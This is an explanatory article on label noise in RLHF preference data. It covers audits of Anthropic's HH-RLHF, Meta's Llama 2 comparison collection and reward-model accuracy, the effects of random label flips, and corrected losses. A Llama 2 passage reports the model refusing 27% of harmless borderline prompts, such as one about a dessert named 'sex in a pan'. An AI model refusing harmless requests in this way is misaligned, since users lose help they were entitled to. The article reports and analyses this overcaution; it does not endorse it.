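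They also had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different stages of training. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the crowdworkers' live conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the scores.

### How much of the dataset is wrong?

Anthropic published the data as HH-RLHF, and it became a standard test case for research on noisy labels. Estimates of the share of bad labels range from under 20% to almost 40%, largely because researchers define "bad" differently.

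The most direct method is to ask people again. For Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, three members of a university lab relabelled 160 pairs. They judged the rejected reply better in 25% of them, and both replies bad in another 25%. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no "both are bad" button, so on pairs of the second kind they had to choose anyway. (A separate relabelling in 2026 found agreement of only 56%.)

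Even apparently clear mistakes can be arguable. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a user who has been asking about dates says that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen reply offers to help design a custom board game, while the rejected one suggests activities such as dancing and hiking. Yeh and colleagues count this as a labelling error, but the crowdworker may have thought that "others" meant other board games.

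In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the dataset's labels using reward models trained on those labels. They trained ten models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the reward gap between the chosen and rejected replies for each pair. For about 25% of pairs the average was below zero, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher despite having trained on the opposite label.

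They then sorted the training pairs by this average, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The results on held-out pairs fell into three groups:

- The lowest 20% of pairs produced models that did worse than guessing.
- The next 20% produced models with an accuracy of about 50%. In one pair with almost no reward gap, a user wants a running routine, and the two replies ask what kind of running and what kind of program.
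- The remaining 60% produced useful models, although the tenth with the largest gaps was not the best.

When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest 20% and trained on them again, accuracy improved.

This result would appear whether the lowest 20% of labels were mistakes or came from a minority with different tastes. The method picks out labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on those labels will learn the opposite pattern. The 25% figure is also unsurprising. A reward model that predicts 72% of labels correctly contradicts the other 28%, and some of those will be honest votes on close pairs.

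Wang and colleagues checked their ranking against GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 ranked lowest. The ranking therefore helps predict where a separate model will disagree with the human labels, but a label that GPT-4 disagrees with isn't necessarily wrong. The ordinary reward model did better on the original human labels than the models trained with flipped or softened labels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to noise. A reader who trusted the crowdworkers more than GPT-4 could instead conclude that the correction had made the reward model worse.

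The corrected reward models did help in the next stage. With no KL penalty, policies trained on them drifted steadily from the starting model, while those trained on the ordinary reward model drifted abruptly late in training. Unlike this result, the win rates depend on GPT-4's judgments, which showed a significant improvement on harmful prompts and a smaller one on ordinary requests.

The highest estimate, 38.97%, comes from a table in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The published dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples, which suggests that the classifier classified each reply separately as chosen or rejected.

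If the classifier saw each reply alone, the 39% figure greatly overstates the noise. It measures disagreement with the classifier about single replies, whereas the crowdworkers compared two. When both replies are good, one must still be labelled "rejected", and a classifier that sees only that reply will reasonably predict "chosen". Cleanlab may then flag the label although the annotator made no mistake. The same table gives only 3.58% for HelpSteer, where each answer has its own rating and this problem doesn't arise.

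Newer AI judges give a lower figure, but they often disagree with each other, so an estimate from a single judge depends a good deal on which one is used. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine test pairs from HH-RLHF, and the model faulted 18.4% of a random sample. The paper also used judges from two other model families. Any two of the three judges agreed on just 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 48%.

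How good the labels look also depends on the standard. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs for safety, and the model rated 87.2% of the rejected replies as safe. Most of the dataset is unusable for someone who wants each pair to contrast a safe reply with an unsafe one, and the paper's filter kept only 8% of it. But a crowdworker who rejected a safe reply because it was less helpful did what Anthropic asked.

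Song and colleagues flagged a small share of the training pairs as suspicious, repaired or removed them, and retrained a policy directly on the preference labels. Its pairwise accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points, about half of what OpenAI gained by doubling its data. None of these audits can establish how many labels are wrong, so researchers measure the effect of noise on training by deliberately flipping a known share of labels.

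## Meta's Llama 2: 1.4 million comparisons in successive batches

Meta collected almost nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic for Llama 2, a family of language models that it released for download in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the largest human-labelled campaign with published figures for every batch. Despite the number of labels, Meta's reward models agreed with annotators on only about 64% of its own test pairs.

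### How Meta collected the labels

Meta selected annotators more strictly than OpenAI had. Applicants took tests of grammar, reading and writing. They also had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of questions about sensitive topics and how to rank answers. In another test, they had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different variants of the model. They then marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta used pairs rather than longer rankings so that it could cover more prompts.

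Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. For safety, they tried to provoke unsafe answers and then picked the safer of two, whereas Anthropic had asked for the more harmful one. Meta's annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals sometimes conflict.

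### Why Meta kept collecting labels on new answers

The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. As the policy improved, Meta collected new labels on the latest version's answers.

A reward model can only learn from the differences between answers that annotators have compared. Suppose an early policy often answers only half the question, so the labels train the reward model to prefer complete answers. Once the policy always answers in full, those labels are still correct but no longer help rank its answers. The reward model must now rank them by subtler differences, such as a small factual error or a needless warning. It has few relevant labels for this, and the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

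Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without fresh data. They don't separate the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of more labels, so Anthropic's comparison of two equally large datasets is better evidence. Old labels did no visible harm when Meta kept public datasets of other models' answers in its training mix. Weekly batches still leave the reward model slightly behind the policy. Fully online collection, which Google DeepMind later tested, is meant to shorten this delay.

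The pairs also became harder to judge. Meta had annotators start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" rose sharply as both answers improved.

### Why accuracy was only about 64%

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The helpfulness model predicted the annotators' choice in 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs, and the safety model did so in 64.5% of the safety pairs. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT, trained on far less data, had predicted about 72% of the choices made by OpenAI's annotators.

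The reward models themselves were not especially weak. The same helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries, although Meta had also trained it on public datasets. GPT-4 scored only 58.6% and 58.1% on Meta's two tests. Most of the explanation lies in how close the test pairs were:

| Accuracy by strength of preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
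|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

If the four ratings had been equally common, the safety model would have averaged 73%, so the test set must have contained many more close pairs than clear ones. As with OpenAI's summaries, the labels annotators were unsure about were the hardest to predict.

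On the safety pairs, the safety model was very good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, which was its main purpose, but poor at ranking two answers that were both safe or both unsafe. It was right 94.3% of the time when only the preferred answer was safe, 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Weighting these figures by how common each kind of pair was in the dataset gives 64.7%, almost exactly the reported average.

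Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. That makes sense early on, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm. But a good policy mostly produces answers of similar quality, so later improvements depend more and more on judging close pairs accurately.

Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models when collection ended, so it had not yet reached the limit set by annotators' disagreement.

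Touvron and colleagues say that annotators agreed more often when the answers were clearly different, but they give no agreement rate for the training labels. They do report agreement for an evaluation of the finished models, in which three annotators compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Gwet's AC2, an agreement coefficient for graded ratings, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was near the bottom of that range for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better. These values can't be compared with OpenAI's 73% or Anthropic's 63%, which are raw agreement rates.

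### Putting the strength of preference into the loss

The usual loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Meta added a margin, m, that depends on the annotator's rating:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the larger of two versions that Meta tried, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose the reward model already scores a significantly better answer 2 points above the other. The ordinary loss is 0.13, so training changes little. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, and training keeps widening the gap. When the label is "negligibly better", the margin is 0, so the loss is unchanged.

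The larger margin raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%, and a margin one-third the size raised it to 63.0%. On pairs where annotators rated one response significantly better, the larger margin raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, but on near-ties accuracy fell from 54.5% to 54.3%.

The margin also pushed rewards towards two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues noted could affect reinforcement learning. With the margin, a reward gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer. Lambert notes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale.

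### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Touvron and colleagues claimed that, all else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Later research supports this more strongly for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They took each model in turn as the true standard and used it to score policies optimised for the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's score was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The correlation may be weaker in practice, because these reward models differed only in random label flips, while real ones can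 also differ in their systematic errors.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested real reward models on picking the best of four answers. Across 113 models, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected from 16 candidates. The researchers also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. The least accurate reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or when its training prompts came from a different source.

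One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy usually gives one of three answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The reward model is perfectly accurate, but the scores are so close that training changes the policy little. Another reward model scores the same answers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, but training with it quickly makes the worst answer less likely.

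Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a mathematical result. Let V be the variance of the rewards over the answers the policy currently tends to write, averaged over prompts. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant / V^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy. The proof assumes exact gradients, while real training uses estimates, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. By this argument, Meta's margin could have helped the policy more than its half-point gain in accuracy suggests. Touvron and colleagues measured the margin's effect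 only on the reward model.

Systematic errors are another reason. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest tended to reward longer answers, while training with the largest kept answer lengths much more stable and produced the best policy once the evaluation corrected for style. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained with one collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks even as its reward kept rising.

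How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weighted each ranking error by how much it was expected to harm training. The weighted score usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

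Meta's claim is most plausible for Meta's own method. The first four of its five RLHF versions used only rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-N answers, and reward-model accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. Meta also built its reward models from its own chat models and kept updating them with labels on recent answers. The claim gives much less reason to choose a ready-made reward model by its benchmark score.

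In one experiment, Meta's researchers held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples and gradually added up to about 100,000 safety samples. The average safety reward rose and the average helpfulness reward stayed the same. These averages did not show that the model had also become more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous or offensive, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". On a set of 210 borderline prompts, the refusal rate reached 27%, a result that Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* highlighted in July 2023.

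### What the labels cost, and what came next

Touvron and colleagues don't say what the labels cost. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, first estimated more than $20 million, then corrected this to about $8 million because he had overlooked that each conversation contained about four turns. The lower figure is about $5.60 per comparison. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, he put the price of a human preference at $5 to $20 and that of an AI judgement at less than one cent. At those rates, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost between $7 million and $28 million, or less than $14,000 with AI judges.

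A project can also start much smaller. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 that delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. At $5 to $20 per comparison, that would buy 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. All these prices are an outside expert's estimates rather than figures from company accounts.

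Meta kept collecting labels in successive batches for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new labels and harder prompts as the models improved. Annotators could now edit the answer they preferred, which gave some prompts three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected.

This time Meta trained only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". OpenAI had found that its annotators' unsure labels were worth keeping, but it had only 65,000 comparisons, and a developer with far more loses less by dropping the least informative ones.

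Meta trained the reward model on labels from every round, but the policy only on the latest batches. It trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses labelled pairs without a reward model. Labels on answers the policy would no longer write are presumably less useful for DPO than for a reward model, which can still learn general distinctions from them.

Some developers now buy no new preference labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an open reward model from the Skywork project to score its policy's answers, and took the prompts but not the labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. This avoids the cost of a labelling campaign, but the developers also give up human judgements of their own policy's latest answers, which Meta paid for each week.

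## Flipping labels on purpose: what random noise does to reward models and policies

Researchers have flipped a known share of labels at random, trained on the result, and found that reward models tolerate a surprising amount of noise. A short calculation explains much of this pattern and helps in deciding whether to spend a labelling budget on more pairs or on more votes per pair.

### How random flips shrink the reward gap

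Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(gap), as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and that each label then flips with probability e. The dataset shows A as the winner if people chose A and the label stayed the same, or if they chose B and the label flipped:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) · σ(gap) + e · (1 − σ(gap)) = (1 − 2e) · σ(gap) + e

As long as e is below 50%, this probability is above one half whenever σ(gap) is, so the better answer still gets most of the labels, and with enough of them a reward model can still learn which answer is better. But the majority is smaller, so the reward model learns a smaller gap. For example, with a gap of 2 and e = 0.2, people choose A 88% of the time, but after flipping only 73% of the labels favour A, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.99.

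| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

When a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, small reward gaps shrink to about 1 − 2e times their original size. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, because a fraction e of the labels are flipped even when the choice is obvious. With 20% flips, no learned gap should exceed 1.39, the gap at which the model predicts that 80% of labels will favor one response.

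The shrunken gaps also no longer add up. If A scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 higher than C, then A scores 4 higher than C. With 20% of labels flipped, the labels imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32 instead. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't match all three gaps.

### What a noisy label is worth

A smaller gap is also harder to detect. With 20% flips, a 60/40 preference looks like 56/44, while the random scatter in the counts stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a lean grows with the inverse square of its size. Flips multiply the lean by 1 − 2e, so when two answers are nearly tied, a noisy label carries only

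(1 − 2e)²

of the information in a clean one. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, gives the same result: at a gap of 0 it is 1/4 for a clean label and (1 − 2e)²/4 for a noisy one.

When 20% of labels are flipped, each label keeps 36% of its information, so a project needs about 2.8 times as many labels. The multiple is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Labels on clear pairs lose even more information about the exact size of the gap between the two answers (they keep 19% at a gap of 2 and a 20% flip rate), but it takes few labels to establish which of two very different answers is better.

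*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a related result for DPO and similar methods. In its model, prompts form two clusters, each with its own preferred answer, and labels are flipped at random. If the clusters are well separated, ranking errors on new prompts stay near zero as long as the flip rate is below 50% by a margin proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many labels, the same inverse-square rule. The margin has to be wider when the clusters are more spread out. Real preference data are much less tidy than two clusters, but the proof does cover training that stops early, as fine-tuning usually does.

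### One label per pair or three?

The factor (1 − 2e)² equals Cohen's kappa if annotators err independently and choose left and right equally often. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the summarization training data, which gives a kappa of 0.44 and an implied error rate of 16.8%. On close pairs, each of their labels therefore counts as 0.44 of a clean label.

Suppose a team can afford 30,000 such labels. It can label 30,000 pairs once each, or label 10,000 pairs three times each and take the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three annotators are wrong, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

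| Use of 30,000 labels | Pairs | Error rate | Worth of each result | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 16.8% | 0.44 | 13,200 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 7.5% | 0.72 | 7,200 |

Taking the majority of three labels more than halves the error rate but leaves the team with a third as many pairs. With less accurate annotators the gap narrows, but single labels stay ahead. At an error rate of 40%, single labels are worth about 1,200 clean ones and majority votes about 880. A majority of three is never worth more than 2.25 times a single label, and it takes three labels to produce.

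The calculation assumes that every pair has a correct answer, that annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, and that the reward model can combine what it learns from different pairs. It also assumes that new pairs are free, which is the assumption most likely to change the answer if it is wrong. If an annotator has to write a prompt or hold a long conversation first, a new pair may cost several times as much as a second label on an existing one. Voting is better when preparing a pair costs more than about 2.1 labels, or when pairs are scarce. With only 10,000 pairs, three votes on each are equivalent to 7,200 clean labels, compared with 4,400 for one vote on each.

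OpenAI's decision to buy mostly single labels for training looks sound for short summaries, since a model can generate them with little compute and training can average out wrong labels. A test set needs different treatment because wrong labels there distort the measurement itself.

### When the policy can compensate

Smaller gaps need not make the policy worse. The policy maximises its reward minus β times the log ratio that measures its drift from the starting model. Suppose flips shrank every reward to 0.6 of its proper size. Then

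0.6 · r − β · log ratio = 0.6 · ( r − (β / 0.6) · log ratio )

The policy that maximises the left-hand side also maximises the original reward with a penalty 1.67 times as strong. It therefore stays closer to the starting model than it should, which the developer can correct by multiplying β by 0.6. Best-of-N needs no correction because it uses only the order of the scores.

Tuning β can't correct a reward model that scores the worse answer higher, because weakening the penalty only moves the policy towards that answer faster. Flips can cause this error because they shrink the gaps between scores without shrinking the random errors that any finite dataset leaves in them. Say the true gap is 0.5 and the reward model estimates gaps with a standard error of 0.3. Without flips, the estimate puts the wrong answer first about 5% of the time. With 20% flips, the gap falls to 0.3 and the wrong answer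 comes first about 16% of the time. More labels reduce that risk.

### How well reward models tolerate flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong.

Their figures support a weaker claim. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so that range covers a larger difference in performance than it suggests. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 93% of it means scoring about 65% and losing a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% means scoring about 55% and losing roughly three-quarters of that advantage.

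The worst case was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The chat version kept 93% on the same data, but Meta had already trained it with RLHF, partly on that dataset. Results on the other three datasets were mostly above 90%.

The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped, as the formula predicts. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from AI models, flipping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. The original reward model was overconfident, and the noise lowered its confidence without making it better at choosing the preferred response.

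In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured gap and accuracy separately. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the full HH-RLHF training set after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. At each flip rate, Wu trained the smaller model with five random seeds and the larger one with three, then tested them all on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

The average reward gap halved with an estimated 16% of labels flipped in the small model and 33% in the larger one. Under the formula, small gaps halve at 25% and large gaps at lower rates, so the small model's result fits the formula and the larger model tolerated more flips than expected. The 33% figure is rough because it comes from a curve fitted through five flip rates, with no measurement between 30% and 50%. It is also weak evidence that larger models tolerate more noise, because in Shen and colleagues' results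 the largest base model lost the most on three of the four datasets.

Accuracy changed much less. The small model lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. OpenAI's summarization results allow a rough check, since each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points. If flips of 10%, 20% and 30% are equivalent to shrinking the dataset to 64%, 36% and 16% of its size, accuracy should fall by about 0.7, 1.6 and 2.9 points. These predicted losses are too low by a quarter to a third, which makes sense if labels on clear pairs lose more information than labels on close ones.

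Flipping labels changed the model's rankings more than its accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs.

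The changes were partly systematic. As the flips weakened the evidence about quality, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% flips. At 50% flips, where the labels contain no information, the reward model still ranked longer answers higher on average.

### Which labels do the damage

Wu also chose which labels to flip by reward gap, reversing either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the largest-gap pairs left it largely intact. In the small model, the order changed on 40% of test pairs after the smallest-gap flips and on 23% after the largest-gap flips.

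Wu's test overstates the harm from ordinary annotator uncertainty. Close pairs are the ones annotators most often get wrong, but annotators who are merely unsure get about half of them wrong, whereas Wu reversed every one. A complete reversal is a consistent pattern that a reward model can learn, so the test shows what happens when annotators systematically misjudge close pairs.

In Wang and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same dataset, by contrast, flipping the labels on the lowest-ranked 20% of pairs improved accuracy. But the reward models scored the rejected reply clearly higher in those pairs, so many of the labels may have been wrong to begin with.

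Errors in the strength of a preference matter far less than errors in its direction. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, using labels on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their loss function learns where on the reward scale each of the seven categories begins and ends. They corrupted the labels in two ways and tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

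| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one step up or down | Replaced with a random label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

A one-step move can turn "better" into "slightly better", or a slight preference into a tie, but it never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. The reward model did as well with every label moved as it did with the original labels. The scores in that column vary by almost four points with no clear trend, which gives an idea of how much chance alone affects these results.

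Replacing labels at random does less damage than flipping the same share, because three of the seven possible labels still favor the correct response. Replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. Ignoring ties, this removes as much signal as flipping 25%. The 8.6-point fall at 50% replacement is therefore roughly what flipping 25% of labels would cause, and it does not show that reward models still work when half their labels are reversed.

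### Why policies seem more sensitive than accuracy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label noise affects the policy itself. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A much smaller policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and they paired these answers at random and labelled the pairs using the scores. They corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels and trained the policy on them with DPO. They used the same reward model's scores to calculate the trained policy's win rate against the untrained one.

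The experiment gave similar results on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped. It did harm only when the labels were completely random.

People often cite this paper for the finding that ten points of noise can cost thirty points of win rate, but that applies only near the top of the range. The overall shape matches the reward model results, with slow losses at first and a steep fall near 50%. The remaining difference has several likely causes:

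- Accuracy has less room to fall. Wu's small model could lose only about 17 points before it was guessing, while a successful policy may start far above a 50% win rate.
- Wu and Shen and colleagues tested accuracy against the datasets' own labels, which contain errors. Many changes in ranking then cancel out, as they did for Wu, whereas Gao and colleagues judged policies by scores that were true by definition.
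- Accuracy counts every pair equally. A policy is trained towards whatever scores highest, so it seeks out the answers that the learned preferences overrate.
- Gao and colleagues kept β fixed as they added noise. Shrunken gaps would have left the policy closer to its starting point, so part of the lost win rate might have been recoverable with a smaller β.

Gao and colleagues tried to protect the policy with a stronger KL penalty, but it didn't help and sometimes made things worse. This is what one would expect if flipped labels already act like a stronger penalty. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful.

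Gao and colleagues' experiment also helps to interpret Wu's test on close pairs. Besides random flips, they tried two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and all three did about the same damage at equal noise rates. Neither of these two made the label on any pair more likely to be wrong than right. Close pairs seem to be harmful when annotators mislabel them more often than not, and much less so when annotators are just guessing.

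Wu used a simpler test, best-of-N, to measure the effect on generated answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Selection with uncorrupted labels raised the clean reward model's score by 0.335. This gain shrank as more labels were flipped and reached zero at 50%, where the labels are random and no reward model could have done better. Yet every corrupted reward model, including the one trained with 50% flips, gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This happens because the highest of 64 scores will nearly always exceed the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless. A rising reward during training is therefore not evidence that the labels were good.

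### Label smoothing and corrected losses

Several training methods aim to reduce the harm from wrong labels. The simplest is label smoothing, which tells the reward model that the chosen answer is better with probability 1 − s, say 90%, instead of with certainty:

loss = −(1 − s) · log σ(gap) − s · log σ(−gap)

Here "gap" is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Smoothing stops the reward model from becoming very confident about any one label, which can limit how much it memorises mistakes, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. Averaged over many labels, smoothing by s changes the target exactly as flipping a further share s of them would, without the added randomness. If 20% flips have reduced a gap of 2 to 0.99, smoothing with s = 0.1 reduces it further, to 0.77.

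A variant sets s according to how strong a preference the annotator reported, for example 0.05 for a strong preference and 0.35 for a slight one. This assumes that annotators know when they may be wrong and that the developer has picked suitable numbers.

Plain label smoothing seems to change little in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) included it as a baseline. With 40,000 training comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 68.5% with smoothing and 68.8% without. With 400,000, it scored 71.5% with smoothing and 72.1% without. On RewardBench, smoothing helped in three of four set-ups and hurt in the other. These tests used the dataset's original labels, with no flips added.

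Duan and colleagues' method builds each reward from a few features and pushes the weights of the rest towards zero. When trained with 40% of the labels flipped, it roughly matched an ordinary reward model trained with 10% to 20% flipped. The method depends on the assumption that a few features explain most real preferences, so that a model restricted to them has less capacity to fit the noise.

A noise-corrected loss does the opposite of smoothing. Write L(label) for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L(reverse) for the loss if the label were the other way round. For a known flip rate e, the corrected loss is

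[ (1 − e) · L(label) − e · L(reverse) ] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the reversed one. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss clean labels would give, so the gaps return to their proper size. Robust DPO (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this kind of correction directly to the policy.

The correction restores the size of the gaps on average but not the lost information, so a project with 20% flips still needs about 2.8 times as many labels. It also gives each wrong label more influence on training. Most importantly, it needs the right flip rate. If a developer assumes 20% when the true rate is 10%, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.44, and for a true gap of 2 the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Underestimating the rate is safer because it only leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected.

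### Finding the noise rate

Having two people label the same pairs gives an estimate of the noise rate, as with the 16.8% above, provided their mistakes are independent. A reward model's accuracy also puts an upper limit on the noise rate. If a share e of the test labels has been flipped at random, even a perfect model can agree with only 1 − e of them, so if a model agrees with 72% of the labels, at most 28% were flipped at random.

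By that limit, some automated estimates are unusable for this purpose. Pan and colleagues' Cleanlab audit flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences between Reddit replies. If the flagged SHP labels were random flips, no reward model could agree with more than 52.2% of SHP's labels. Yet Gao and colleagues list one that agreed with 73.7%.

A single rate is also unrealistic, because annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a separate error rate for each answer with the help of a small set of trusted labels. Their method works on single answers with a label of good or bad, and has two steps:

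1. An estimator predicts two chances for each answer: that a "good" label became "bad", and that a "bad" one became "good". It uses these to work back from the noisy labels to the likely true ones, and adjusts its predictions until the recovered labels match the trusted labels on similar answers.
2. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss that uses each answer's own two rates.

The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. On HelpSteer, an ordinary reward model did worse than always predicting the average rating, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of −0.19. CleanRM reached 0.34, but only 0.10 when restricted to one rate for every answer. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.665 for one trained against the ordinary reward model.

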